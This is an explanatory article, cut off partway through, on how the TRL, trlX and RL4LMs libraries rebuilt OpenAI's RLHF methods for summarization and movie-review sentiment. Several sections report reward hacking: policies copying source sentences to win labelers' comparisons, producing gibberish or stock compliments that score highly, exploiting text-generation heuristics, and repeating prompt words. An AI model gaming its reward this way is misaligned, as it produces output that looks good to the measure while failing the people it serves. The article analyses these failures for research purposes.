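# TRL, trlX and RL4LMs: how the first open RLHF libraries rebuilt OpenAI's preference-learning results

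## What had OpenAI published, and what was left to rebuild?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more outputs from a language model and pick the best one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI applied this method to text in two papers that later open-source work started from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2 to continue passages from books and to summarize. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues) used larger models and concentrated on summarizing Reddit posts.

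Between 2020 and 2023, three open libraries gave people outside the large laboratories working code for RLHF: TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), which Leandro von Werra started; trlX, from the research group CarperAI; and RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI. Their reference tasks were movie-review sentiment and summarization, which were similar to OpenAI's. Whether they reproduced OpenAI's results depends on what counts as reproduction. Code can run and increase the reward without producing text that human readers find better. A run can also show the same trend as OpenAI's, with reinforcement learning beating supervised training, but have a very different score.

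### The pipeline

The process begins with a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In the 2020 version, developers first fine-tune it on Reddit posts followed by the "TL;DR" summaries that the posters wrote themselves. The result is the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Reinforcement learning will change one copy of it, called the policy, while another copy, the reference model, stays frozen so that developers can measure how far the policy has drifted.

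Then come the human comparisons. A labeler reads a post $x$ and two summaries of it and picks one. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a post and a summary. Write $y_w$ for the summary the labeler picked and $y_l$ for the other. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

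where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. The $\sigma$ term is the predicted probability that the labeler picks $y_w$: 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the preferred summary leads by one point, about 95% when it leads by three. Only the gap counts, so the zero point is free, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores until the Reddit authors' own summaries averaged zero.

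In 2019, labelers chose one of four outputs, and the loss was the negative logarithm of $e^{r(x,y_b)} / \sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}$, where $y_b$ is the chosen output. With two options, this is the same as the pairwise loss. Both papers print their loss without the minus sign, so minimizing the formula as printed would train a reward model to score rejected outputs higher than chosen ones.

In the last stage the policy writes summaries and training adjusts it towards higher reward. The reward for a whole summary is

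$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

with $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The subtracted part is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Since the log-probability of a summary is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the penalty splits into one charge per token. The reward model scores only finished summaries, so its score arrives at the last token, $T$:

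$$R_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the main 2020 runs, the reward falls by about 0.035 points when the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does.

Without the penalty, small as it looks, the model's text becomes incoherent. Ziegler and colleagues print continuations from a sentiment run with no penalty, and they are strings of positive words with "easily" repeated back to back. They also describe a coding error that flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty in a run that finished while they were asleep. The model kept writing natural language but optimized for the worst possible rating, which under the labelers' instructions meant sexually explicit text.

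A score that comes only at the end leaves open which tokens earned it. The value head, an added output that predicts at each token the reward still to come, deals with this. Call its prediction $V_t$. If the prediction rises after a token, that token went better than expected:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

$A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and the sum is generalized advantage estimation. The discount $\gamma$ is 1 in both papers, so a late reward counts in full. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the value head. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate covers one token and uses the head's next prediction for what follows. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the total reward that followed minus the head's current prediction. Values in between (0.95 in 2020) add a little bias from an imperfect value head but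 reduce noise.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, turns the advantages into updates. The policy writes a batch of summaries and then takes several training steps on that same batch. Let $w_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(w_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

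With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage improves the objective only until $w_t$ reaches 1.2. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering the probability helps only until $w_t$ falls to 0.8. The clip limits each update relative to the most recent policy, and this baseline resets with every batch, so the policy could still drift arbitrarily far over a long run. The KL penalty discourages that drift by tying the policy to the same reference model throughout training.

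### GPT-2, sentiment and copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. For their two style tasks, they first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so it already wrote in the style of a book before any reinforcement learning. The model then received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus and wrote 24 more. Labelers working through the data company Scale AI saw four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one for the sentiment task, or the most "vividly descriptive" one for the descriptiveness task.

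They tested the machinery first on a synthetic reward, with a 124-million-parameter model. A classifier trained on Amazon product reviews stood in for the human: its log-odds that a text was positive served as the true reward, and a simulated labeler always picked the continuation with the higher value. Between 20,000 and 60,000 simulated choices were enough to train a reward model that worked nearly as well as giving PPO the classifier's score directly. Knowing the true reward $r_s$, they could also estimate the best policy possible for a given amount of drift, which has the form

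$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r_s(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy reweights the reference model's distribution over continuations by the exponential of the reward. PPO was still well short of that policy after two million continuations, the length of the main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap. When PPO uses the classifier directly as its reward, no human preferences are involved, so the run tests the optimizer but not the reward learning.

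With real labelers, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Labelers preferred the tuned model to the starting model on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. (The paper's introduction gives 86% for sentiment, but its results table and the accompanying post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), give 88%.) They also preferred the sentiment model 77% of the time to one trained on the Amazon classifier, so the synthetic reward was a poor substitute for asking people. More labels made almost no difference. Labelers preferred a sentiment model trained on 20,000 comparisons to the one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time.

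Summarization was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 comparisons using Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They gathered the comparisons online, with labelers judging fresh samples from the policy during training while the researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model. On Reddit, labelers preferred the resulting policy's summaries to a supervised model's 97% of the time and to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers were right to worry about the second figure, because the policy was mostly copying. It took 71% of its sentences on Reddit, and 98% on news, whole from the source. A baseline that repeated the source's first three sentences beat it 55% to 45% on Reddit.

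The copying policy was more accurate than the supervised model. OpenAI checked 30 Reddit summaries from each and found 26 accurate from the copying policy and 8 from the supervised model. But OpenAI disagreed with the labelers' low opinion of the human-written summaries, which it judged accurate and better at conveying the overall message. It explained that its instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and that spotting copied sentences was the fastest way to do the job. A policy can therefore win 96% of comparisons and still summarize badly if the judges are the same people whose habits it learned.

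These percentages were also noisier than their precision suggests. The Reddit policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues concede that training runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human judges was too expensive. The advantage of online over offline data collection on Reddit is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its table. OpenAI had not shown that it could reproduce the summarization numbers an outsider would have been trying to match.

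### Reddit summaries, done again

Stiennon and colleagues set out to fix the labeling. They collected labels in large batches instead of online, trained about 80 contractors, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their agreement with the researchers throughout. They used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The value function, which had shared the policy's network in 2019, now had a separate network of the same size, initialized with the reward model's weights. In a direct comparison, the separate network reached higher reward, though it used more memory.

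*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) took its text from a public collection of about three million Reddit posts. According to its appendix, the researchers removed duplicates and kept only posts from chosen forums that were at most 512 tokens long. For supervised training, they also kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. PPO doesn't need human summaries, so they used a wider set of 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning.

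Labelers made 64,832 comparisons over the project. They judged whatever summaries the team had at the time, including reference summaries written by the posts' authors, SFT samples and the output of earlier PPO policies. The team trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The authors admit they had no systematic plan and say their results "could likely be replicated with a simpler, more systematic approach".

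The main measure is the win rate against the reference summaries. The 1.3B policy after PPO won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7B policy, OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports a win rate of 70%, or 65% after correcting for length. The correction matters because the policies had learned that labelers liked longer summaries and wrote close to the length limit. The supervised win rates at 1.3B and 6.7B would be the most useful comparison for anyone rebuilding the work, but they appear only as points on a chart. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave the 6.7B policy the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

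On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B SFT model, the 6.7B reward model agreed with a labeler 70.8% of the time and the 1.3B reward model 65.8%. Two labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. Each figure has an error of about two points, so the larger reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler could. People disagree about which summary is better, so an accuracy of around 70% is close to what the task allows. On pairs written by the PPO policies, where the differences are finer, the reward models' agreement with labelers dropped to about 62%.

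ROUGE measures word overlap between a generated summary and a human-written one. At the sampling setting used in the human evaluations, the PPO policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the SFT models, even though labelers preferred the PPO policies. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between SFT samples, but only about 50% between samples from the trained policies, no better than chance. The 2019 paper shows the same pattern more starkly. Its copying policy had an average ROUGE score of 11.2 on Reddit, against 11.9 for the supervised model that it beat 97% of the time. A small team will be tempted to report ROUGE because it is much cheaper than human evaluation, but a faithful copy of OpenAI's result should show the score falling a little.

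The reward score can also be misleading. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to judge the results. Quality rose at first, then fell while the predicted quality kept rising, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. In OpenAI's example of a summary produced under the weakest penalties, a man's question about taking up gymnastics becomes "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". A rising reward curve, the first thing any of the open libraries would plot, therefore doesn't show whether a policy is getting better or worse.

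### What OpenAI released

The two papers came with very different packages.

| | 2019 repository | 2020 repository |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Reward model and PPO, for labels collected in advance | No training commands in the README |
| Code for running models | Sampling from a trained policy | Sampling summaries and scoring them with the reward model |
| Human data | Labels from the experiments, made on the 774M model's outputs | 64,832 comparisons, plus the evaluation ratings |
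| Trained models | 124M versions, including reward models | 1.3B SFT model, reward model and PPO policy |
| Text data | None listed in the README | The filtered Reddit posts and summaries |

The README of OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* (2019) gives commands for training a reward model, for tuning a policy against it and for doing both together. OpenAI had tested the code only on the 124M model, while the published human evaluations used the 774M model. The repository has no code for producing labels, and the paper limits the release to the offline case, so nobody could rerun the online summarization experiments from it. The code depended on an old version of TensorFlow, and OpenAI had tested training on machines with eight data-center GPUs. OpenAI later archived the repository with a warning that the code might no longer work. The release was still a complete PPO loop for a language model,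 and its learning curves gave others a specific target. Matching those curves is a declared goal of one later project, *lm human preference details*.

OpenAI released no such training loop for summarization. The README of the second repository, which accompanies *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), describes its contents as code "to run our models", and its instructions cover testing, sampling and scoring. In the paper, OpenAI promises inference code for the 1.3B models but no training code, and does not offer the 6.7B models. The released data, however, let an outsider train an SFT model on the same posts and a reward model on the same human choices, and compare new summaries with those of OpenAI's own small policy. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open rebuild, compares its models with that released 1.3B checkpoint.

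Outsiders could not watch OpenAI's PPO stage run. The appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists the KL coefficient, learning rates, batch sizes, $\gamma$, $\lambda$, the number of passes over each batch and the total of one million episodes, but omits the clip range $\varepsilon$, the weight of the value function's loss and any rescaling of the advantages. The 2019 code could fill some of these gaps, but it used a shared value network, a smaller model and different tasks, and nothing in the 2020 release confirmed that OpenAI had kept the same choices. The compute required was another obstacle, since reinforcement learning on the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days. The 64,832 comparisons were judgments of text written by people and by OpenAI's models, so a reward model trained on them would have to score a different model's writing when someone else used it to train their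 own policy.

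## Does TRL's movie-review example reproduce an OpenAI result?

Leandro von Werra wrote TRL in 2020, the year after OpenAI released its TensorFlow code for the GPT-2 experiments. He used PyTorch, another machine-learning framework, and built on Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running pretrained language models. In his early README, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, he wrote that TRL's PPO code "largely follows the structure" of the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues.

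TRL rebuilt about half of what OpenAI had released. Its first notebooks contain a GPT-2 model with a value head, a PPO trainer, an ordinary sentiment classifier and two movie-review experiments. Unlike OpenAI's code, the notebooks don't train a reward model on human comparisons. The trainer needs only a prompt (which TRL calls a query), a response and a number for the reward. That number can come from a person, a function or another model, and in the README's smallest example it is 1.0.

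At first TRL supported only GPT-2. It later became a Hugging Face library, and the documentation for version 0.2.1, Hugging Face's *TRL*, also lists two other families of language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A later Hugging Face README still included the movie-review task among its examples, alongside more ambitious projects such as training the model GPT-J to write less toxic text.

### One training step

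Von Werra's log of the movie-review run, *trl showcase*, includes the prompt "It's a shame that". The policy continued it with "this is also the best movie I've ever seen! And it's still" and stopped mid-sentence because TRL had set the response length in advance. A sentiment classifier then scored the prompt and response together, and its score of 4.17 is the external reward.

Next, TRL runs the same text through the policy and the reference model and records the log-probability that each gives to every token of the response. The difference, multiplied by the KL coefficient, is the charge for that token. Suppose the policy had given each of the 15 tokens one and a half times the probability that the reference model did. At a coefficient of 0.2, the starting value in the notebook, the charges add up to

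$$15 \times 0.2 \times \ln 1.5 \approx 1.22$$

and the response is worth 4.17 − 1.22 = 2.95 in total. The value head's predictions turn this total into an advantage for each token, and PPO makes four passes over a batch of 256 such responses. TRL then takes 256 new prompts and starts again. Most of the time goes into the PPO update, according to the run's write-up, Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, and generating the text comes second.

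The loop can go wrong when the probabilities used to sample the text differ from those used to score it. According to the write-up, PPO had exploited the text-generation heuristics in Transformers. This could happen if the generator blocks the end-of-text token until the response reaches a minimum length. The policy can shift probability onto the blocked token, making the tokens that the generator does pick less likely under the policy than under the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is then negative, so subtracting it as the KL penalty raises the reward even though the writing is no better. In the notebook, von Werra switches off the minimum length and two common filters that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, so that the text is sampled from the policy's own probabilities.

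### The IMDB run

The IMDB dataset has 50,000 movie reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Before any reinforcement learning, von Werra fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on these reviews for one pass, so the starting model already produced text that read like a review. Each prompt is the opening of a real review. In the 2020 run, the prompts were five tokens long and the responses 15. A later version of the notebook uses prompts of 2 to 7 tokens and responses of 4 to 15; it lists the ranges as 2 to 8 and 4 to 16, but its sampler excludes the upper end. In both versions, the policy generates a fragment of a review, about a sentence at most.

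That later version, Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, belongs to TRL 0.1.1 and takes its reward from DistilBERT, a compact language model that von Werra had trained to classify IMDB reviews. The classifier outputs two numbers (logits), $z_+$ for positive and $z_-$ for negative, and they translate into a probability:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(z_+ - z_-)$$

For "this movie was really good!!", the positive and negative logits are 2.56 and −2.29, which give a 99.2% probability that the text is positive. For "this movie was really bad!!", they are −2.73 and 2.34, which give a probability of 0.6%. The reward is the positive logit, $z_+$. Since the two logits in each sentence are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, the reward is roughly half the log-odds that the text is positive.

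The run that von Werra published in 2020 took 100 steps of 256 reviews each, or 25,600 samples, and used BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives. The whole process took about two hours on a single P6000 GPU. The later notebook stops after 79 steps and takes about two hours on a V100. The model card for the 2020 run, *GPT2-IMDB-pos*, shows three prompts with continuations from before and after training:

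| Prompt | Before | Reward | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'd never seen a | heavier, woodier example of Victorian archite... | 3.30 | film of this caliber, and I think it's wonder... | 4.16 |
| I love John's work | but I actually have to write language as in w... | −1.90 | and I hereby recommend this film. I am really... | 4.16 |
| I's a big struggle | to see anyone who acts in that way. by Jim Th... | −1.60 | , but overall I'm happy with the changes even ... | 2.65 |

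The first row is a warning about the classifier, which gave 3.30 to a remark about Victorian architecture.

The later notebook compares the two models on 16 random prompts. The mean reward rose from 0.16 to 1.69 and the median from −0.55 to 2.48. If the positive and negative logits remain roughly equal in size and opposite in sign, the median response went from about a 25% chance of being positive to about 99%. The mean stayed well below the median after training, so a few of the 16 must still have scored badly. Sixteen prompts are too few to measure the gain precisely, but the change in the median is large.

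The reward curve from training uses far more samples than the before-and-after test. In the 2020 run, the first ten steps produced a wide spread of mediocre scores, and then a solid band of high ones appeared. The later notebook's curve should be read more cautiously because its data loader doesn't shuffle the reviews. If the dataset lists negative reviews before positive ones, the prompts become more positive partway through the run, which by itself raises the reward a little. The before-and-after test avoids this problem by giving both models the same prompts.

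Von Werra also warns in the notebook that the policy had probably not settled at its target drift of 6 nats (KL divergence measured with natural logarithms), and he recommends training longer or starting with a higher coefficient. A higher coefficient holds the policy closer to the reference model, so he presumably saw more drift than he wanted.

### Positive, negative or neutral on request

In a second experiment, von Werra put "[negative]", "[neutral]" or "[positive]" in front of each prompt, and the policy had to match that sentiment. This run took 200 steps and 51,200 samples. The examples in *GPT2-IMDB-ctrl* show that the policy did so at least some of the time. After "I watched this movie when", it wrote "it was released and was awful" under the negative string and "I was younger it was wonderful" under the positive one. The two responses received rewards of 3.13 and 4.23, so the reward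 for a negative review is high when the prompt begins with "[negative]".

This is a harder test of the training loop than the first experiment because the same words earn different rewards after different prompts. A policy that used one positive phrase everywhere would do well in the first experiment, but here it would lose reward whenever the string was "[negative]". The generated text is rough, though. One neutral response includes "a bit of Rocket power.783287", and a positive one that earned a reward of 4.21 contains "is't just jus".

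OpenAI had no such task in 2019, so the plain version is the one to compare with its results.

### Is there an OpenAI number to match?

OpenAI ran its sentiment task twice, first with a classifier as the source of reward and then with people.

| | TRL's IMDB run (2020) | OpenAI, classifier reward | OpenAI, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Movie reviews | Books | Books |
| Policy | GPT-2, 124M, fine-tuned on IMDB | GPT-2, 124M, fine-tuned on BookCorpus | GPT-2, 774M, fine-tuned on BookCorpus |
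| Prompt, then response | 5 tokens, then 15 | 32–64 tokens, then 24 | 32–64 tokens, then 24 |
| Reward | Positive logit of a classifier trained on IMDB | Log-odds from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews | Reward model trained on human choices, 5,000 in the main run |
| Training samples | 25,600 | 2 million in most runs | 2 million |
| Evaluation | The same classifier | The same classifier | Majority of three labelers on each of 1,024 excerpts |

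The middle column shows the OpenAI run most similar to TRL's. Both runs use a small GPT-2 model, a frozen classifier, a KL penalty and PPO, and the classifier's score rises in both, so TRL agrees with OpenAI on the trend. But the scores themselves can't be compared, because the texts, classifiers and units all differ. The curves that Ziegler and colleagues published show how an Amazon classifier scores passages in the style of a novel, while TRL's median of 2.48 comes from an IMDB classifier. TRL's run also used about one eightieth as many training samples.

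TRL's example is further from reproducing OpenAI's headline figures. Von Werra would have needed labelers to test the 88% figure for sentiment. OpenAI's policy trained on human choices also beat the one trained on the Amazon classifier, which justified collecting human preferences. TRL's example has no equivalent comparison because its only policy was trained on a classifier.

OpenAI published no number for the movie-review run to match, and Hugging Face does not claim otherwise in TRL's documentation. In its *Sentiment Tuning Examples*, "reproduce" means rerunning TRL's own IMDB example.

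Human opinion about films reaches the policy through the classifier, which learned from labels that reflect whether each reviewer liked the film. It is therefore reasonable to object to calling the task free of human preferences, but nobody compared two of the policy's outputs and picked the better one, and the classifier never learned from anything the policy wrote. In OpenAI's version with human labels, the reward model starts out untrained on the task, and the experiment tests whether a few thousand human choices are enough to train it. TRL's example can't test this because a finished classifier supplies the reward.

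Three years later, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and von Werra did try to match OpenAI's sentiment curves, in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a forerunner of the 2024 *N+* paper. They got OpenAI's old TensorFlow code running, which worked only on a machine with eight 32GB V100 GPUs, and wrote a PyTorch version to compare with it. Some of OpenAI's text data had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar datasets. With the same data and settings, the two programs produced nearly identical learning curves for sentiment and descriptiveness. The researchers did not repeat the human evaluations, so even this much closer match adds no evidence about the 88%. Unlike the IMDB run, however, it compared the new code with a specific curve and could have failed to reproduce it.

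### What does a rising classifier score prove?

The movie-review example shows that the main parts of the loop work together. The policy's samples reach the classifier, the scores reach PPO, and the updates make high-scoring text more likely. If von Werra had flipped the sign of the reward, as OpenAI once did by accident, the score would have fallen. This was worth checking in a library that had just moved PPO for language models to a new framework, and the check took only two hours on one GPU.

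The movie-review example is a weak check on the details, because positive sentiment is an easy target and a slightly faulty program can still hit it. For example, the later notebook separates the response from the prompt by keeping the last $n$ tokens of the output, where $n$ is the requested length. If the model stops early, those tokens include part of the prompt, and PPO trains on tokens the policy didn't generate. Early stops are probably rare in such short responses, and the reward would rise anyway. A wrong KL coefficient could also go unnoticed, because the classifier's score would still rise, perhaps even further if the penalty were too weak.

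The classifier's score also doesn't measure how well the text is written. In von Werra's log, the prompt "This is one military drama" continues with "listen to. Practises the seemingly intelligent pacing and humor of gonzo action", which scored 3.71. The text is ungrammatical and a reader wouldn't call it a good review, but it contains the sort of words that appear in positive reviews.

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty, it produced gibberish that averaged about +8.0 on the Amazon classifier, a 99.97% probability of being positive. In the printed samples, the policy gave the same opening, "! These These These sound flowed instantly", to three unrelated passages. They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more tokens, but the output was still gibberish.

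TRL has a KL penalty and its published samples are far better than that. Still, the penalty leaves room for a milder failure, in which every review turns into the same few compliments. Imagine a policy that answers every prompt with one glowing sentence that scores 4, and suppose the reference model would write that sentence one time in a million. The penalty at a coefficient of 0.2 is

$$0.2 \times \ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 2.8$$

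which leaves a total of 1.2. The median response before training scored −0.55 with no penalty, so the stock sentence pays. The drift in this example is 13.8 nats, more than twice TRL's target, and TRL raises the coefficient when the drift is too high. But it does so by about half a percent per step at most. Even with the drift too high from the start, the penalty would need about 70 steps to cancel the sentence's score of 4, and the 2020 run lasted only 100.

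The average reward would not reveal the problem. The classifier scores each response separately, so 256 copies of a good compliment score as high as 256 different ones. To detect the repetition, someone would have to count repeated phrases or read a batch of outputs side by side. Von Werra's log allows this because it stores prompts, responses and rewards at every step, but his before-and-after comparison summarizes only the rewards. A separate measure of fluency would also help, and RL4LMs later added one to its IMDB experiments.

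*Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced a later training method, used larger models for its IMDB experiment. According to its appendix, republished by HackerNoon as *fine tuning gpt 2 for imdb sentiment analysis*, this was because the small default models wrote low-quality text and the rewards were somewhat inaccurate.

### trlX's version

CarperAI's trlX includes the same task, called "Positive Sentiment", and its *Examples* describes three ways to train for it. With PPO, the policy maximizes the score of a classifier trained on IMDB, as in TRL. With Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), the model learns from existing reviews rather than generating new text during training. Positive reviews get a reward of 1 and negative ones 0, and the model estimates which tokens tend to lead to the higher reward. The third method is supervised fine-tuning on only the positive reviews.

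trlX's PPO version can start from a different model than TRL's. The sample code in *Implementing RLHF*, a Weights & Biases tutorial on trlX, uses plain GPT-2, whereas TRL starts from a GPT-2 already trained to write reviews. Plain GPT-2 has to learn to sound like a movie review as well as a positive one, so some of the rise in reward may come from learning to write reviews at all. The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a model of general web text instead of a model of reviews. The documentation page doesn't name a starting model for the example, so other trlX runs may use a different one from the tutorial's.

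The tutorial calls its reward "hand-crafted" because the user writes a function around an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier and passes that function to trlX. The Transformers tool that the tutorial uses for this returns probabilities by default, whereas TRL's notebook turns off the conversion to get the raw logit. When a response goes from 99% to 99.9% positive, a probability reward rises by 0.009, but the positive logit rises by more than 1, assuming the positive and negative logits are equal and opposite. TRL's policy therefore keeps gaining reward for more effusive text even when the classifier is already nearly certain. Under TRL's reward, the stock sentence gained enough to outweigh its penalty. With a probability reward, the penalty would still be 2.8 at the same coefficient, but the reward could no longer offset it because a probability can't exceed 1.

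For this reason, the two libraries can't be compared by their reward curves, even though both use IMDB and PPO. A mean reward of 0.9 would be nearly perfect on a probability scale but unremarkable on TRL's scale.

TRL's example doesn't compare PPO with supervised fine-tuning on positive reviews alone, which is an option in trlX. That method needs no classifier, value head or PPO, and it should also make the model's reviews more positive. TRL's notebook compares the tuned policy only with a model trained on both positive and negative reviews, so the gain in reward isn't evidence that reinforcement learning was needed.

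## What did RL4LMs test, and what did it find?

RL4LMs mainly compares reinforcement learning with plain supervised training, which TRL's example never did. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022) asked whether reinforcement learning was a practical way to train language models. Critics had called it much less stable than supervised training, and researchers disagreed about whether a team's budget would be better spent on more human-written examples. Ramamurthy and colleagues, several of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released a library (RL4LMs), a benchmark (GRUE) and a new algorithm (NLPO). They presented the work in a talk at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, which listed it among the top 25% of papers.

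### Each token is an action

RL4LMs treats text generation as a reinforcement learning environment in the style of Gym, a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments. The state starts as the prompt, and each action adds one token to it. The episode ends when the model produces the end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, and the reward usually comes only then. Each step has about 50,000 possible tokens for GPT-2 and 32,000 for T5, the Google model used in most of the RL4LMs experiments.

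Because the interface is standard, the developers could adapt existing algorithms (PPO, A2C and TRPO) from stable-baselines3, a general-purpose library. According to the README of AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, a user picks the dataset, reward, algorithm and model in a configuration file and starts training with one command. The reward function receives both the policy's output and the human-written reference text, so it can compute word-overlap scores such as ROUGE.

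Two parts of the design are close to OpenAI's. The value function has its own network, as in OpenAI's 2020 work, but it starts from the language model because there is usually no reward model to copy. The library also applies a KL penalty to each token and adjusts the coefficient during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The paper's penalty formula has the wrong sign. It subtracts $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi$, which would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model, but the results suggest that the code has the sign right.

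### Seven tasks and one experiment with human choices

GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation) has seven tasks. The paper's abstract says six, probably because the developers added the dialogue task in an update. The movie-review task uses GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the others use T5-base with 220 million. The researchers train each policy on a single reward but score it on many metrics, so a policy that games one metric should score poorly on the others.

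Here is how Ramamurthy and colleagues summarize the automatic scores, where "RL alone" means starting from the pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning:

| Task | What the model writes | RL alone beats supervised? | Supervised, then RL, beats supervised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A positive ending for a movie review | Yes | Yes |
| CommonGen | A sentence using a given set of words | No | Yes |
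| CNN/DailyMail | A summary of a news article | No | Yes |
| ToTTo | A sentence describing table cells | No | Yes |
| WMT-16 | A German translation | No | Yes |
| NarrativeQA | An answer to a question about a story | No | Yes |
| DailyDialog | A reply in a conversation | Yes | No |

Starting from an SFT model matters most where the pretrained model is bad at the task. Without SFT on CommonGen and ToTTo, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that writes nonsense, and the policy learns to repeat parts of its input. On CommonGen, the researchers subtracted a point for copying phrases from the prompt, but still saw policies get high scores for bad text, which is known as reward hacking. Given "apron cut hat kitchen sausage", one policy without supervised training wrote "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat".

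These rewards are mostly formulas or ready-made classifiers, so most of the RL4LMs experiments use reinforcement learning without human feedback. This matters because ROUGE predicts human preferences poorly, on news as well as on Reddit. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ROUGE matched labelers' choices between news summaries 55.2% of the time. The 6.7B reward model matched them 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

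Ramamurthy and colleagues did run the full human loop once, on CommonGen. They showed crowdworkers 417 pairs of sentences, with three people choosing the better one in each pair, and trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to predict the majority choice. The reward was

$$r = \text{METEOR} + \frac{\text{preference score}}{1 + \text{number of missing words}}$$

where METEOR is another measure of overlap with reference texts. In a new round of comparisons, people chose the resulting policy's sentences 682 times and those of a policy trained on METEOR alone 587 times. That is a win rate of about 54%. It's a small gain, but it came from a tiny set of comparisons, and it is the RL4LMs result closest in kind to OpenAI's. Even here, the policy's reward was part metric and part human preference.

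### How NLPO restricts the policy's choices

The researchers suspected that the sheer number of possible tokens was a main cause of unstable training. NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization) is PPO with a changing list of permitted tokens:

1. Keep an older copy of the policy, called the masking policy.
2. At each position, rank the tokens by the masking policy's probabilities and permit the smallest set whose total exceeds $p$, usually 0.9. This is the top-p rule.
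3. Set every other token's probability to zero in the current policy, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and sample the next token.
4. Score the finished text, subtract the KL penalty, compute the advantages and update the policy as in PPO.
5. After every $\mu$ updates, replace the masking policy with a copy of the current one.

If $V^p$ is the permitted set, the policy samples from

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a\mid s) \,/\, \sum_{b \in V^p} \pi(b\mid s) & \text{if } a \in V^p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

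Suppose the prompt is "The film was" and the vocabulary has five tokens:

| Token | Masking policy | Permitted? | Current policy | Chance of being sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.40 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| good | 0.30 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| dull | 0.22 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| the | 0.05 | No | 0.05 | 0 |
| purple | 0.03 | No | 0.09 | 0 |

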